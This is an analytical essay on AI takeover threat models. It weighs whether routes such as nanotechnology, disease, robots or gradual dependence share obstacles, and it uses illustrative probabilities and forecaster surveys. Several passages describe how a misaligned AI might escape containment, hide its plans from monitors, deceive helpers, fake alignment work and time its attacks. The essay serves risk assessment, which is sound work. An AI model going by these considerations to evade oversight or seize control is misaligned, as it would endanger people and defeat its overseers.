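| 1 year | Robot factories in *The Industrial Explosion* | 10 years |
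| 1 week | The faster growth that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 10 weeks |
| 1 to 3 days | Fruit flies with plenty of food | 10 to 30 days |
| 1 hour | Yudkowsky and Soares's claim for molecular factories | 10 hours |

Doubling the five million industrial robots of 2025 ten times would produce about 5.1 billion, or roughly one for every person of working age. The industry expects far less growth. The federation forecasts that annual installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, about 7% a year.

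Humanoids are a better starting point for replacing people who climb poles and mend machines. If the 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 doubled ten times, the total would be about 39 million, close to Cotra's guess that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or five if shipments kept quadrupling every year, as they recently have.

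These are almost exactly Cotra's dates, but the match is partly luck. Her guess about the number of people is very rough, early growth from a tiny base rarely lasts, and many of the robots would wear out along the way. The calculation also assumes that one robot can replace one worker, which Lee doubts. If robots can't do that for another twenty years, building 39 million of them sooner would not make an AI self-sufficient.

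The table slightly exaggerates the advantage of molecular machines, because robots have a head start. Five million half-tonne robots would weigh 2.5 million tonnes. Starting from a single diamond machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, molecular machines would need about 79 doublings to match that weight. This would take about 79 years at one doubling a year, but only a little over three days at one an hour. After ten more hours at the faster rate, they would weigh about a thousand times as much as the robots.

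Robots could plausibly replace human industry, but this would probably take years. An AI whose industry doubled every hour could start from almost nothing after an attack, while one that depended on robots would have good reason to wait before attacking.

### Starting again from scraps

Some people think that an AI could attack much earlier and rebuild from what was left. In the forum exchange about an AI left alone with a solar panel and two robots, the defender argued that a real AI would be far better off, because it would have copies of itself and many such sets of equipment around the world. The critic replied that such equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The critic thought that even if some survived, the AI might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild, because people have used up the most accessible resources and the AI would have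 very little computing power.

The critic's "weeks or months" is a reasonable guess for how long the power grid would last, since it needs constant attention, but not for solar panels. The defender pointed out that solar cells can work for thirty years. Home systems often shut down when the grid fails, but a competent engineer could probably work around this with car batteries and common parts. The critic conceded this point.

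Chips might also last a long time. AI Impacts says a GPU lasts five to seven years, while the defender had seen reports of GPUs lasting decades and expected an AI to keep its chips cool and free of dust. Either lifespan might be enough, because people would leave so many chips behind. The defender thought an AI could find hundreds of millions in data centres. If it had 100 million, ran a million at a time and wore out each batch in six years, the supply would last 600 years, provided unused chips kept well.

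The robots are the weaker part of the plan. The defender noted that students have built remotely controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, even without proper fingers. But the students could buy motors, batteries and bearings from an industrial economy. Lee's worry about elbow motors becomes more serious when nobody is making new ones. A robot that cooks is also much less useful here than one that can repair a broken robot. An AI that attacked today would have more than two robots. It could look for tens of thousands of humanoids, although most of them are in China and many were built to entertain people.

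Eventually the AI would have to make its own chips. The defender argued that it could use a much simpler process than today's industry does, because companies have designed theirs to keep costs down. Electron-beam lithography machines, which draw a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons, can produce finer details than the light-based machines in the most advanced factories. The defender considers them far easier to build, but they are so slow that no company would use them to make chips in bulk. An AI with no competitors could accept the slow pace and run millions of them in enormous warehouses.

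This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would have to recreate TSMC's whole supply chain. But somebody would still have to make the millions of machines, along with pure silicon, chemicals and a steady supply of electricity. If Lee is right that billions of people might need decades to restart existing chip factories, a few thousand clumsy robots would probably need longer to build new ones. The critic gave no calculation for the estimate of 300 to 3,000 years, and a growing population of fast-thinking AIs might be much faster, but a few decades still looks optimistic.

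The AI might not need new chips for centuries, but it would need new solar cells, batteries and robot joints much sooner. Its survival would probably depend on whether its robots could learn to make replacements before the old ones wore out. That seems possible for a very capable AI with no opposition, but much less likely if human survivors were breaking its solar panels.

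## Obstacles that the different routes share

An AI could try to take over using nanotechnology, disease, robots or hacking, or by waiting until people trusted it with everything, but each route has serious problems. People who expect a takeover often answer that the problems of any one route hardly matter, because the AI has several to choose from and only one has to work. This is a disjunctive argument, one that treats an outcome as likely because any of several routes would produce it. The argument is strong if the routes would fail for separate reasons, but much weaker if they have a shared bottleneck (an obstacle they all have to get past), because then they will tend to fail together.

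### How the chances combine

Suppose an AI has five routes and each has a 20% chance of success, so that each fails 80% of the time. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, the chance that at least one route works is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Now suppose that all five routes begin with the same step, such as getting free of the developer's control, and that the AI has a 25% chance of managing it. After that, each route works 80% of the time. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. But three times out of four the AI never gets past the first step, and then it has no routes at all. The chance that at least one works is

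0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵) ≈ 25%.

More generally, if the AI passes the shared step with probability s, and each of n routes then works with probability r, the chance that at least one route succeeds is s × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]. This can't be higher than s, however many routes there are. In every row of this table, each route taken alone has a 20% chance of success.

| Chance of passing the shared step | Chance of each route after that | At least one of five routes works | At least one of ten routes works |
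|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared obstacle) | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 25% | 61% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 25% |

Someone who studied each route separately would find 20% in every row, so they could not tell which row describes the real world. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

### Sotala's disjunctive scenarios

Critics complained that takeover stories require a whole chain of events, in which the AI escapes, becomes powerful, and does so quickly enough that nobody notices. Kaj Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that there are several pathways, "each of which could be sufficient by itself", so people would have to block all of them.

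The post describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. In the first, somebody discovers how to build general AI when powerful computers are already cheap, and suddenly there are thousands or millions of AIs. In the second, AIs design faster hardware for themselves, which lets them design the next generation sooner. In the third, they design cleverer AIs. In the fourth, people gradually hand over work to machines.

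*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) extended this to the whole course of a takeover. Its table lists options under five headings: how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it is when it turns against people, where its capabilities come from, how it becomes free to act, and whether there is one AI or several. Each of Sotala's example scenarios combines options from all five. In the "classic takeover", for instance, a single AI undergoes an intelligence explosion, escapes and gains a decisive advantage. The table lists biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation and "something else" as dangerous abilities, and does not mention nanotechnology.

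The options under each heading are alternatives, but the AI needs at least one from every heading. An AI that could design a terrible weapon would still need the freedom to use it, so a precaution that blocked every way of becoming free would stop all the scenarios. Sotala gives good reasons to doubt that any single precaution could do this. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it to make money or because they trusted it. It might also stay officially confined while running a company in practice, because its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

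Sotala allows for connections between pathways, mainly where one helps another. For example, cheap hardware could speed up the design of better hardware, and an AI that had gained power gradually could later make itself much more powerful. Sotala also recognizes some limits that pathways share. An AI that needs people to make its hardware can only improve as fast as they work, though Sotala thought that machines might already do much of the manufacturing by then. Neither post gives any probabilities, so "sufficient by itself" means that one route could be enough, but we can't infer from it whether the total probability is closer to 67% or 25%.

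Other writers have put the shared steps at the centre. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause a nuclear accident. At the top level, six conditions must all hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
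- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from causing harm.

None of these conditions concerns a weapon. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, but if each condition had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%. Access to many effective weapons would not change that figure unless the weapons also helped the AI escape containment or made it harder to deter.

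The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes a conjunctive model as one in which several conditions must all occur, so the disaster can't be more likely than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them. The entry lists the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk as conjunctive and Soares's as disjunctive. It calls both types simplifications, because real disasters can mix "and" with "or". Takeover looks like such a mixture, and the important question is how much of the difficulty lies in the steps that every route shares.

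### Experiments at the speed of matter

Even an AI that thinks very fast would have to wait for physical tests, because cells take time to grow and metal takes time to wear out. This holds back nanotechnology more than any other route, because nobody has built anything like the machines in "AGI Ruin", and titotal expected slow laboratory work to delay even a very advanced AI. A disease would start from living things that already work, but the AI could not test how it spread around the world without starting the attack. Robots also need a great deal of testing, but companies already do this openly, so it would delay the AI without exposing it. The need for testing hardly affects gradual loss of control, because firms find out what AI can do in the ordinary course of business.

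Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down somewhat. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would be only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

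They think this comparison makes the limit look stricter than it is, because a clever AI could also reduce the time spent on experiments. Besides using existing data and faster equipment, it could run many rough tests at once, or skip a test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They conclude that the constraint is likely to be "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem".

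Their historical examples give this reply some support, though slightly less than they suggest. Researchers on the Human Genome Project mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with better methods and equipment, but the project still took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that careful thinkers did not need to wait for the eclipse, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But relativity is an unusually simple theory that makes precise predictions about planets. A new molecular machine would have many parts that could interfere with each other, and researchers would not have centuries of records of how those parts behave, as astronomers had for the planets.

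Preparing for several possibilities also becomes harder as the number of unknowns grows. An engineer can prepare for one yes-or-no question by allowing for both answers, but ten such questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. A good design may work under most of them without handling each one separately, but with enough unknowns it will be easier to do the experiment.

### What recent laboratories show

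AI systems now design molecules and run experiments, which gives some direct evidence of how much testing better design can remove. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the chemical sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets, and every target had at least one success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, originally reported.

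The success rate was much higher when the model improved something that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound their targets. In a similar test on fragments of five medical antibodies, 179 of 272 new sequences (66%) still bound.

If designs succeed or fail independently and 11% of them work, a laboratory has to test about 26 for a 95% chance of at least one success. If 70% work, three are enough. The laboratory can test all 26 together, so the lower success rate uses more material but not necessarily more time. Yudkowsky and Soares have this in mind when they say that an AI could run many tests in parallel.

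Suppose an AI builds a machine from ten new parts without testing them, and all ten must work. If each part has a 70% chance of working, the AI has about a 3% chance of success. At 11% each, it has practically none. An AI that first tested many versions of each part could overcome this in a few rounds, as long as parts that worked separately also worked together. Attaching to a target is also one of the simpler things a protein can do, and much simpler than working as a factory. The results therefore suggest that better design can greatly reduce the number of rounds of testing, but that today's models still need some. They don't show how many a superintelligence would need. OpenAI's newest internal model already does better than RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer-based test of protein design, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the requirements compared with 27.8%.

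Automated laboratories address the same problem by making each round faster. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* described work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on making proteins outside living cells. OpenAI considers repeated trial and error the bottleneck in much of life science. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system designed and ran the experiments, interpreted the data and proposed new hypotheses. It cut the protein's cost by 40% and raised the yield by 27%. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that this took 36,000 experiments over six months, or about 200 a day, with very little human intervention.

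That is impressive, but 36,000 experiments are a lot for a 40% saving on a process people already knew how to run. The project is stronger evidence that an AI can run huge numbers of experiments than that it can succeed without them. However, GPT-5 is well behind today's best models, and a more capable AI might have needed far fewer experiments.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots mix and bake powders to find new materials, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, everything stops and an alert wakes a graduate student. The lab's results also need checking. In 2023 its scientists announced that it had made dozens of new materials in days, but they later had to correct their paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new.

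Google has had a similar experience with an AI agent that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes how the agent appeared to have found a better molecule, until a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still review its designs and supervise the robot. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an updated version of the robot scientist Eve studies yeast, proposing experiments and refining its hypotheses from the results, according to the university's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026).

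Automated laboratories make routine experiments quicker, and an AI would probably have to repeat some of them because of false results. A fast, fully automated biology laboratory would help an AI build protein-based nanotechnology or make a disease, so both routes may become practical at about the same time.

### People who help

Until machines can do all the physical work, an AI needs people to do some of it. The nanotechnology route in "AGI Ruin" needs the fewest people, just the staff of a few commercial laboratories and one unwitting assistant. If the chemistry took hundreds of attempts, though, the AI would need that assistant, or a whole laboratory, for much longer. A disease would also require laboratory work, and the RAND team thought the AI would have to persuade people to help. Robots depend on far more people, including everyone in the supply chains for chips and motors, but those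 people work willingly because their employers pay them.

This obstacle therefore hinders a secret project more than a profitable one. A laboratory that checked its customers and asked what each order was for might stop both a protein factory and an engineered disease, but those checks would not stop a company from buying robots.

Human help is also easier for a confined AI to get than it might seem. Besides money and trust, Sotala's list of reasons for freeing an AI includes crime, terrorism, the belief that confining it is wrong, and desperation, as when somebody is dying and hopes the AI will find a cure. One such person is enough to release one AI. Keeping thousands of people at work on a suspicious project would be much harder, so the many reasons for helping once don't show whether enough people would help for long enough.

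Automated laboratories reduce this obstacle but do not yet remove it. An AI that can send instructions straight to machines has fewer people to deceive, but somebody still has to refill supplies and clear jams. Those people may not understand the experiments well enough to recognize a dangerous one, but they can still turn off the power if something worries them.

### Being noticed

People could discover a takeover attempt in the AI's reasoning, in the places where it gets things made, or during the attack. Monitoring the AI's reasoning and computer use is an obstacle to every route, because the AI has to plan whichever one it takes. If Kraus is right that developers could learn to spot plotting, they would not need to know whether the plot involved robots or a virus.

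The routes differ more in how much the AI has to hide once it starts making things. With nanotechnology or a disease, it has to hide both its intentions and its laboratory work. With robots, it has to hide only its intentions, and gradual loss of control needs no secrecy.

Longer preparation also gives people more chances to notice the AI. If an AI had a 3% chance of giving itself away each month, it would stay hidden for three years only about a third of the time. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, takes about three years, while the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario takes a week. Setbacks that lengthen the work, such as a failed experiment or a helper who quits, increase the risk of discovery.

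The risk of discovery also weakens MIRI's reply that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks and needs only one to work. In a simple example, each attack has a 20% chance of success, preparing each one adds a separate 10% risk of exposure, and exposure makes all of them fail. An AI with one attack would succeed 18% of the time. With five attacks it would succeed about 40% of the time, compared with 67% if there were no risk of exposure. With ten, its chances would fall to about 31%, because it would probably be exposed before it could use any of them.

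An AI might survive being caught, particularly if it had copies that nobody could find, which would make extra attacks more useful. It could also choose projects that were legitimate business until the last moment. But an AI that has to hide its plans has a reason to prepare fewer attacks, so we can't simply add up every attack it might make.

### Opposition from people and other AIs

People can fight back once they know the AI is hostile. This obstacle matters least for very fast nanotechnology and most for a build-up of robots, unless the AI hides its hostility until it controls the robot army.

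Other AIs could oppose an AI attempting a takeover much faster than people could. Barrett and Baum call this "AI enforcement", in which one or more AIs stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. The enforcers must be able and motivated to intervene. If the first AI to become powerful can keep its lead, it has to be the enforcer, because later ones will be too weak. Enforcement would affect every route to takeover. Loyal AIs could look for suspicious orders at laboratories, design vaccines and guard robots against hackers. If those AIs changed sides, all these defences might fail at once.

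Sotala points out that rivals can also make an AI more dangerous. An AI with no competitors can wait until it is almost sure of winning. One that expects a rival to strike first may attack even with a slim chance of winning, because its chances will be worse later. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems turn on humanity while still fairly weak, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala calls the power to do such damage a "major strategic advantage", meaning enough power to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, but not necessarily enough to take over.

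A world with many AIs therefore gets more attempts, each less likely to succeed. Four independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 68% of the time. But attempts made one after another are not fully independent either. People might learn from the first attack and tighten their defences, making later attacks less likely to succeed. Or the first attack might leave governments so disorganised that the next AI's attack would be easier, a danger Sotala also describes.

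### If intelligence loosens every obstacle

Someone convinced by the disjunctive argument can accept that the routes share these obstacles and still expect a superintelligence to overcome them. A cleverer AI would need fewer experiments and be better at finding helpers, hiding its plans and outmanoeuvring its opponents. If intelligence helps in all these ways, the routes would tend to succeed or fail together, depending on how clever the AI is.

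The earlier formula covers this case if s is the chance that the AI is clever enough to get past the common obstacles. If five routes would then each work 80% of the time, somebody who puts s at 25% gets a total of 25%, while somebody who is certain that the AI will be clever enough gets 99.97%. Adding more routes would change neither answer noticeably, and the second person would already get 96% with two. Nearly all their disagreement is over s, so they may be arguing about the wrong thing when they debate whether an AI would use drones or diseases.

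Greater intelligence could plausibly reduce these obstacles, but probably not all equally. It can reduce the number of experiments needed more easily than it can make a cell divide faster. A more intelligent AI can also hide from its human supervisors more easily, unless they have tools that read its thoughts directly.

How well opponents can resist an AI depends on how clever it is compared with them. Sotala similarly writes that the skill needed to attack with a disease depends on how good the world's defences are. If AI progress also gives people loyal AIs that are nearly as capable as the attacker, the attacker may gain no advantage from that progress. If one AI pulls far ahead, or if none of the others is loyal, opposition could stop being an obstacle, and so could the other obstacles.

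People have mostly guessed at how long a very capable AI would need for any of these routes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a more careful method. Researchers would choose one technology, state their assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they can control, and then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop it. Using the same assumptions for nanotechnology, diseases and robots would also help show which of them are limited by the same laboratories or human labor.

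## How removing nanotechnology changes the odds and the timing

If every route to takeover faces the same obstacles, ruling out one route reduces an AI's chance of success only slightly. Nanotechnology matters more if it lets the AI avoid an obstacle that blocks the other routes. Simple arithmetic shows how much more, although all the probabilities used are illustrative.

### Deleting one route from five

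Suppose again that an AI has five routes, including nanotechnology, and that each route alone has a 20% chance of success. The table shows the chance that at least one route works, with and without nanotechnology.

| What the routes share | With nanotechnology | Without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 59% | 8 points |
| All five need one step, which has a 25% chance | 25% | 25% | Less than 0.1 points |
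| The other four need the 25% step, but nanotechnology avoids it | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| All five need one step with a 50% chance, and the other four also need a second step with a 50% chance | 35% | 25% | 10 points |

The drop always equals the chance that nanotechnology would succeed and every other route would fail.

In the first row, each route fails independently of the others. This is probably the least realistic case, because the same AI plans every attempt and the same people watch it.

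The second row describes a world where the hard part is something like getting free of the developer, and almost any method works after that. An AI would have no chance to use nanotechnology until it got free, and by then it could do without it. Barrett and Baum's fault tree fits this world best, because none of its six conditions concerns a weapon.

People who think the case for AI takeover depends on nanotechnology have something like the third row in mind. The other routes might fail because the AI would have to keep people's trust for years while robots and factories multiply, a step that an AI with nanotechnology could skip.

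The last row is probably the closest to reality. Even the AI in "AGI Ruin" has to get past its developer's monitoring, but after that it avoids the long build-up. If so, removing nanotechnology noticeably lowers the odds of takeover but leaves most of the danger in place.

The drop also depends on how likely nanotechnology was thought to succeed. In the third row, removing it lowers the total by about three-quarters of the chance it was given. Someone who thought the chemistry nearly hopeless and gave it a 2% chance would lower their total by 1.5 percentage points, while someone who gave it 50% would lower theirs by about 38.

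These examples slightly exaggerate the effect, because an AI that couldn't use nanotechnology would put more effort into its other plans. They also apply only to takeover. In a world where people still do most of the physical work, the other four routes have little chance of causing sudden extinction, so ruling out nanotechnology removes nearly all of that risk.

### Three intervals

Without nanotechnology, a takeover might also come later. We can divide the wait by three milestones. First, AI becomes capable enough to plan and carry out a takeover if given the means. Then it becomes able to win a conflict with humanity, and finally it stops needing people to keep it running. The last two can happen in the opposite order, as in *AI 2027*, where the AI builds its factories before it attacks.

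Removing nanotechnology doesn't change the first interval, because companies improve AI with chips, data and better software. In "AGI Ruin", the second and third intervals end almost together, because the same molecular machines defeat humanity and replace its industry. Without those machines, at least one of those two intervals has to be longer.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, estimated most of these waits in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2034. His next milestone is a "point of no return", when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this comes within three years of the first milestone, 50% within ten, and 75% within fifty. He adds in a footnote that the AI must have a plan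 for producing power and running data centres after humans are gone, so the estimate covers the second and third intervals together.

These numbers don't explicitly depend on nanotechnology. Alexander thinks the easiest way for an AI to reach the point of no return early is to become superhumanly persuasive, and removing nanotechnology wouldn't affect that route. Other writers have estimated the intervals separately.

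| Interval | With nanotechnology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Until AI is capable enough | Even odds by 2034 (Astral Codex Ten) | The same |
| From then until it could win a conflict | About a week (Yudkowsky in 2008) | Less than a year (Christiano) to about three years (the Sable story) |
| From then until it no longer needs people | Almost nothing, because the same machines supply its industry | Months (Kokotajlo) to 10 or 20 years (Lee) |

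These estimates start from slightly different points, so the comparison is rough. Lee, for instance, counts from the first prototype robot that can do what a person can. If Yudkowsky's estimate of a week is right, removing nanotechnology adds between a few months and two decades. One attendee at a 2026 meeting on existential risk gave a figure near the lower end, guessing that AI would be able to do nearly all computer jobs one to three years before it could do nearly all jobs, because robots would be the limiting factor.

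But the week is the most doubtful number in the table. A LessWrong commenter accepted for the sake of argument that something like Drexler's machines could exist, but still expected that developing them would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Kokotajlo gave a million superintelligences only even odds of building a powerful nanofactory within a few years. If nanotechnology takes that long, robots may be ready first, in which case removing it would add no delay.

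Advanced nanotechnology is also unlikely to exist already when an AI could use it. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 1–2% if AI has not transformed the world by then. It also predicts a long period of development with clear warning signs. That prediction is about human researchers, though, and a superintelligence working in secret might give fewer signs.

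### What people could do with the time

A longer wait gives people more time to make AI safe, possibly with AI's help. Alexander considers the least capable AI that could solve the alignment problem. If it arrives before any AI that could bring about the point of no return, people can put millions of copies to work on alignment. Nanotechnology threatens this plan because it might let a fairly early AI take over. Without nanotechnology, the dangerous AI would probably arrive later, while the helpful one would arrive at the same time. However, a misaligned AI might only pretend to work on alignment.

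People might also get a warning. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten the public as much as the September 11 attacks or the arrival of COVID-19 did. Smaller accidents are more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters from May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, both groups put even odds on its happening by 2035. People would have no time to learn from such an accident if an AI could take over the next week, but they might if it needed another five years.

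Forecasters in the survey generally agreed that faster AI progress would be more dangerous because policy and society would have less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This is only indirect evidence about nanotechnology, because AI in the rapid scenario is also much more capable and can match or surpass the best humans at both physical and mental tasks.

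Laws restricting AI would also have more effect without nanotechnology. In one forum discussion, a commenter imagined ten equally rich blocs of countries, nine of which restrict AI. A hostile AI in the tenth would start with a tenth of the resources it might have had, and would need a little over three doublings to make up the difference. The commenter calculated that if the AI's industry doubled every week, the laws would delay it by about four weeks. If it relied on robot factories that doubled once a year, the same laws would delay it by more than three years.

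A failed attempt would also set the AI back more. Suppose that a safeguard stops 93% of escape attempts. An AI that could try ten times would get through at least once about 52% of the time, but if its developer shut it down after the first failure, its chance would be 7%. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that nanotechnology would be quick similarly argued that methods for controlling untrusted AIs work much better if an escaped copy can't soon build its own industry, because it then has little power outside the company that made it. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which develops such methods, points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that failed attempts could themselves kill many people.

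### Why the time might not help

People may spend the extra years building the robots and factories that the AI lacks, while the AI behaves well and waits. Those years would then pass without a failed takeover attempt, and perhaps without any warning. Alexander argues that a warning may not come, because a superintelligence would probably be clever enough not to act rashly.

Dependence on AI would also grow during the wait, so a delay would reduce the risk only if safety improved faster than dependence grew. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a takeover has a 25% chance of success today, and that each year people have a 5% chance of making one impossible, perhaps by solving alignment or banning dangerous systems. After ten years the risk would have fallen to about 15%. But if AI were by then running so much of the economy and the armed forces that an attempt would succeed half the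 time, the risk would be about 30%.

Alexander was similarly cautious about lowering the odds of doom to account for a deliberate pause in AI development. Alexander put the overall chance of doom at 20%, then gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. Multiplying the 20% by the 60% chance of no such pause would give 12%, but Alexander left the estimate at about 20%. Alexander's reasons were that pauses are more likely in worlds that were already fairly safe, and that a pause mostly postpones the danger, which doesn't lower the chance that doom ever happens.

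A delay caused by missing technology is worse than a pause in AI development in one respect, because the AIs keep improving throughout it. Its advantage is that governments would get the extra years without having to negotiate an agreement, though they would still have to use them.

### What forecasters have estimated

No survey or forecasting tournament seems to have asked for the chance of an AI takeover both with and without nanotechnology. Several have asked about extinction separately from lesser catastrophes, which helps a little because nanotechnology matters most to the claim that everyone would die.

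The largest of these was the 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters also estimated the danger from engineered diseases. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, gives these median forecasts about AI:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
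| Human extinction by 2100, if human-level AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if human-level AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than a catastrophe with survivors. The ratio of the medians suggests, very roughly, that the superforecasters considered extinction a fifth as likely as catastrophe and the experts a quarter as likely. Extending the forecast by a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. That would make sense if many superforecasters had a slow process in mind and the experts a fast one, though the last two rows come from a follow-up survey that fewer people answered.

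In explaining their forecasts, the teams that expected disaster mentioned nanobots alongside biological weapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and inventions nobody has thought of. Their opponents said that the logistics would be extremely challenging, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Self-copying machines that took few resources to make would overcome both problems better than any other weapon on the list, so removing them should lower some of these estimates. Hadshar does not report how much weight anyone gave each weapon.

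Forecasters on the website Metaculus were less optimistic about survivors. A Metaculus page by Tamay lists a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. A 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people alive, so the forecast could come true without a weapon that reaches everyone.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that looked for the causes of the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. At the end, the median forecast for the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

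Both the worried group and the sceptics gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

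Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement, including whether an advanced AI would still find it difficult to kill every living human. The sceptics said the development of lethal technologies would be among the events most likely to change their minds, while the worried group's most important questions were about alignment. A convincing demonstration of nanotechnology would therefore probably change the sceptics' views more than a proof that it was impossible would reassure the worried group. Over a thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed, giving 30% and 40% chances that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or extinction.

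### Deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and extinction would be about 25% likely. Greenblatt attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion after the takeover, when the AIs might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere, and only a few points to the takeover itself.

Removing nanotechnology would therefore leave most of Greenblatt's estimate unchanged. The estimate counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, which is plenty of time for ordinary factories to spread. A takeover might be less likely without nanotechnology, but Redwood Research raises the possibility that weaker AIs would kill a larger share of humanity while taking over, because they would otherwise be less sure of winning.

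These figures depend heavily on whether the AIs would care about people even slightly, since keeping humans alive would take very little of their resources. Greenblatt thinks they probably would care. A reader of the notes put the chance at no more than 10–15%, and another writer expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover. That disagreement is about what the AIs would want, so nanotechnology has little bearing on it.

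### Who would change their estimate

For one forum commenter, removing nanotechnology changes the timing of an AI takeover but not the odds. The commenter put the chance of doom at 70% and wrote that the argument needed only things that are clearly possible, such as persuasion, hacking, engineering and warfare. They would not have been surprised if AIs took as long as five years to gain power by those means.

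The LessWrong commenter who expected slow experiments took the opposite view. They thought a significant part of the probability of doom, though not all of it, depends on a superintelligence being able to make supply chains trivial. Without that ability, they thought takeover would be "quite a lot harder" and would require much more of the AI. Their opponent disagreed, and expected that even if nanotechnology were impossible, an AI would hack nearly every computer in the world within weeks, then pay, trick or threaten people into doing the rest.

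Other people's estimates depend on which disaster they are estimating. In the forum discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low, what scenarios make up*, one respondent gave a single-digit percentage chance that AIs suddenly take over and then quickly kill everyone, and a higher chance of human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over a very long period. Someone with these views could rule out nanotechnology completely and lower their overall estimate by only part of the smaller number.

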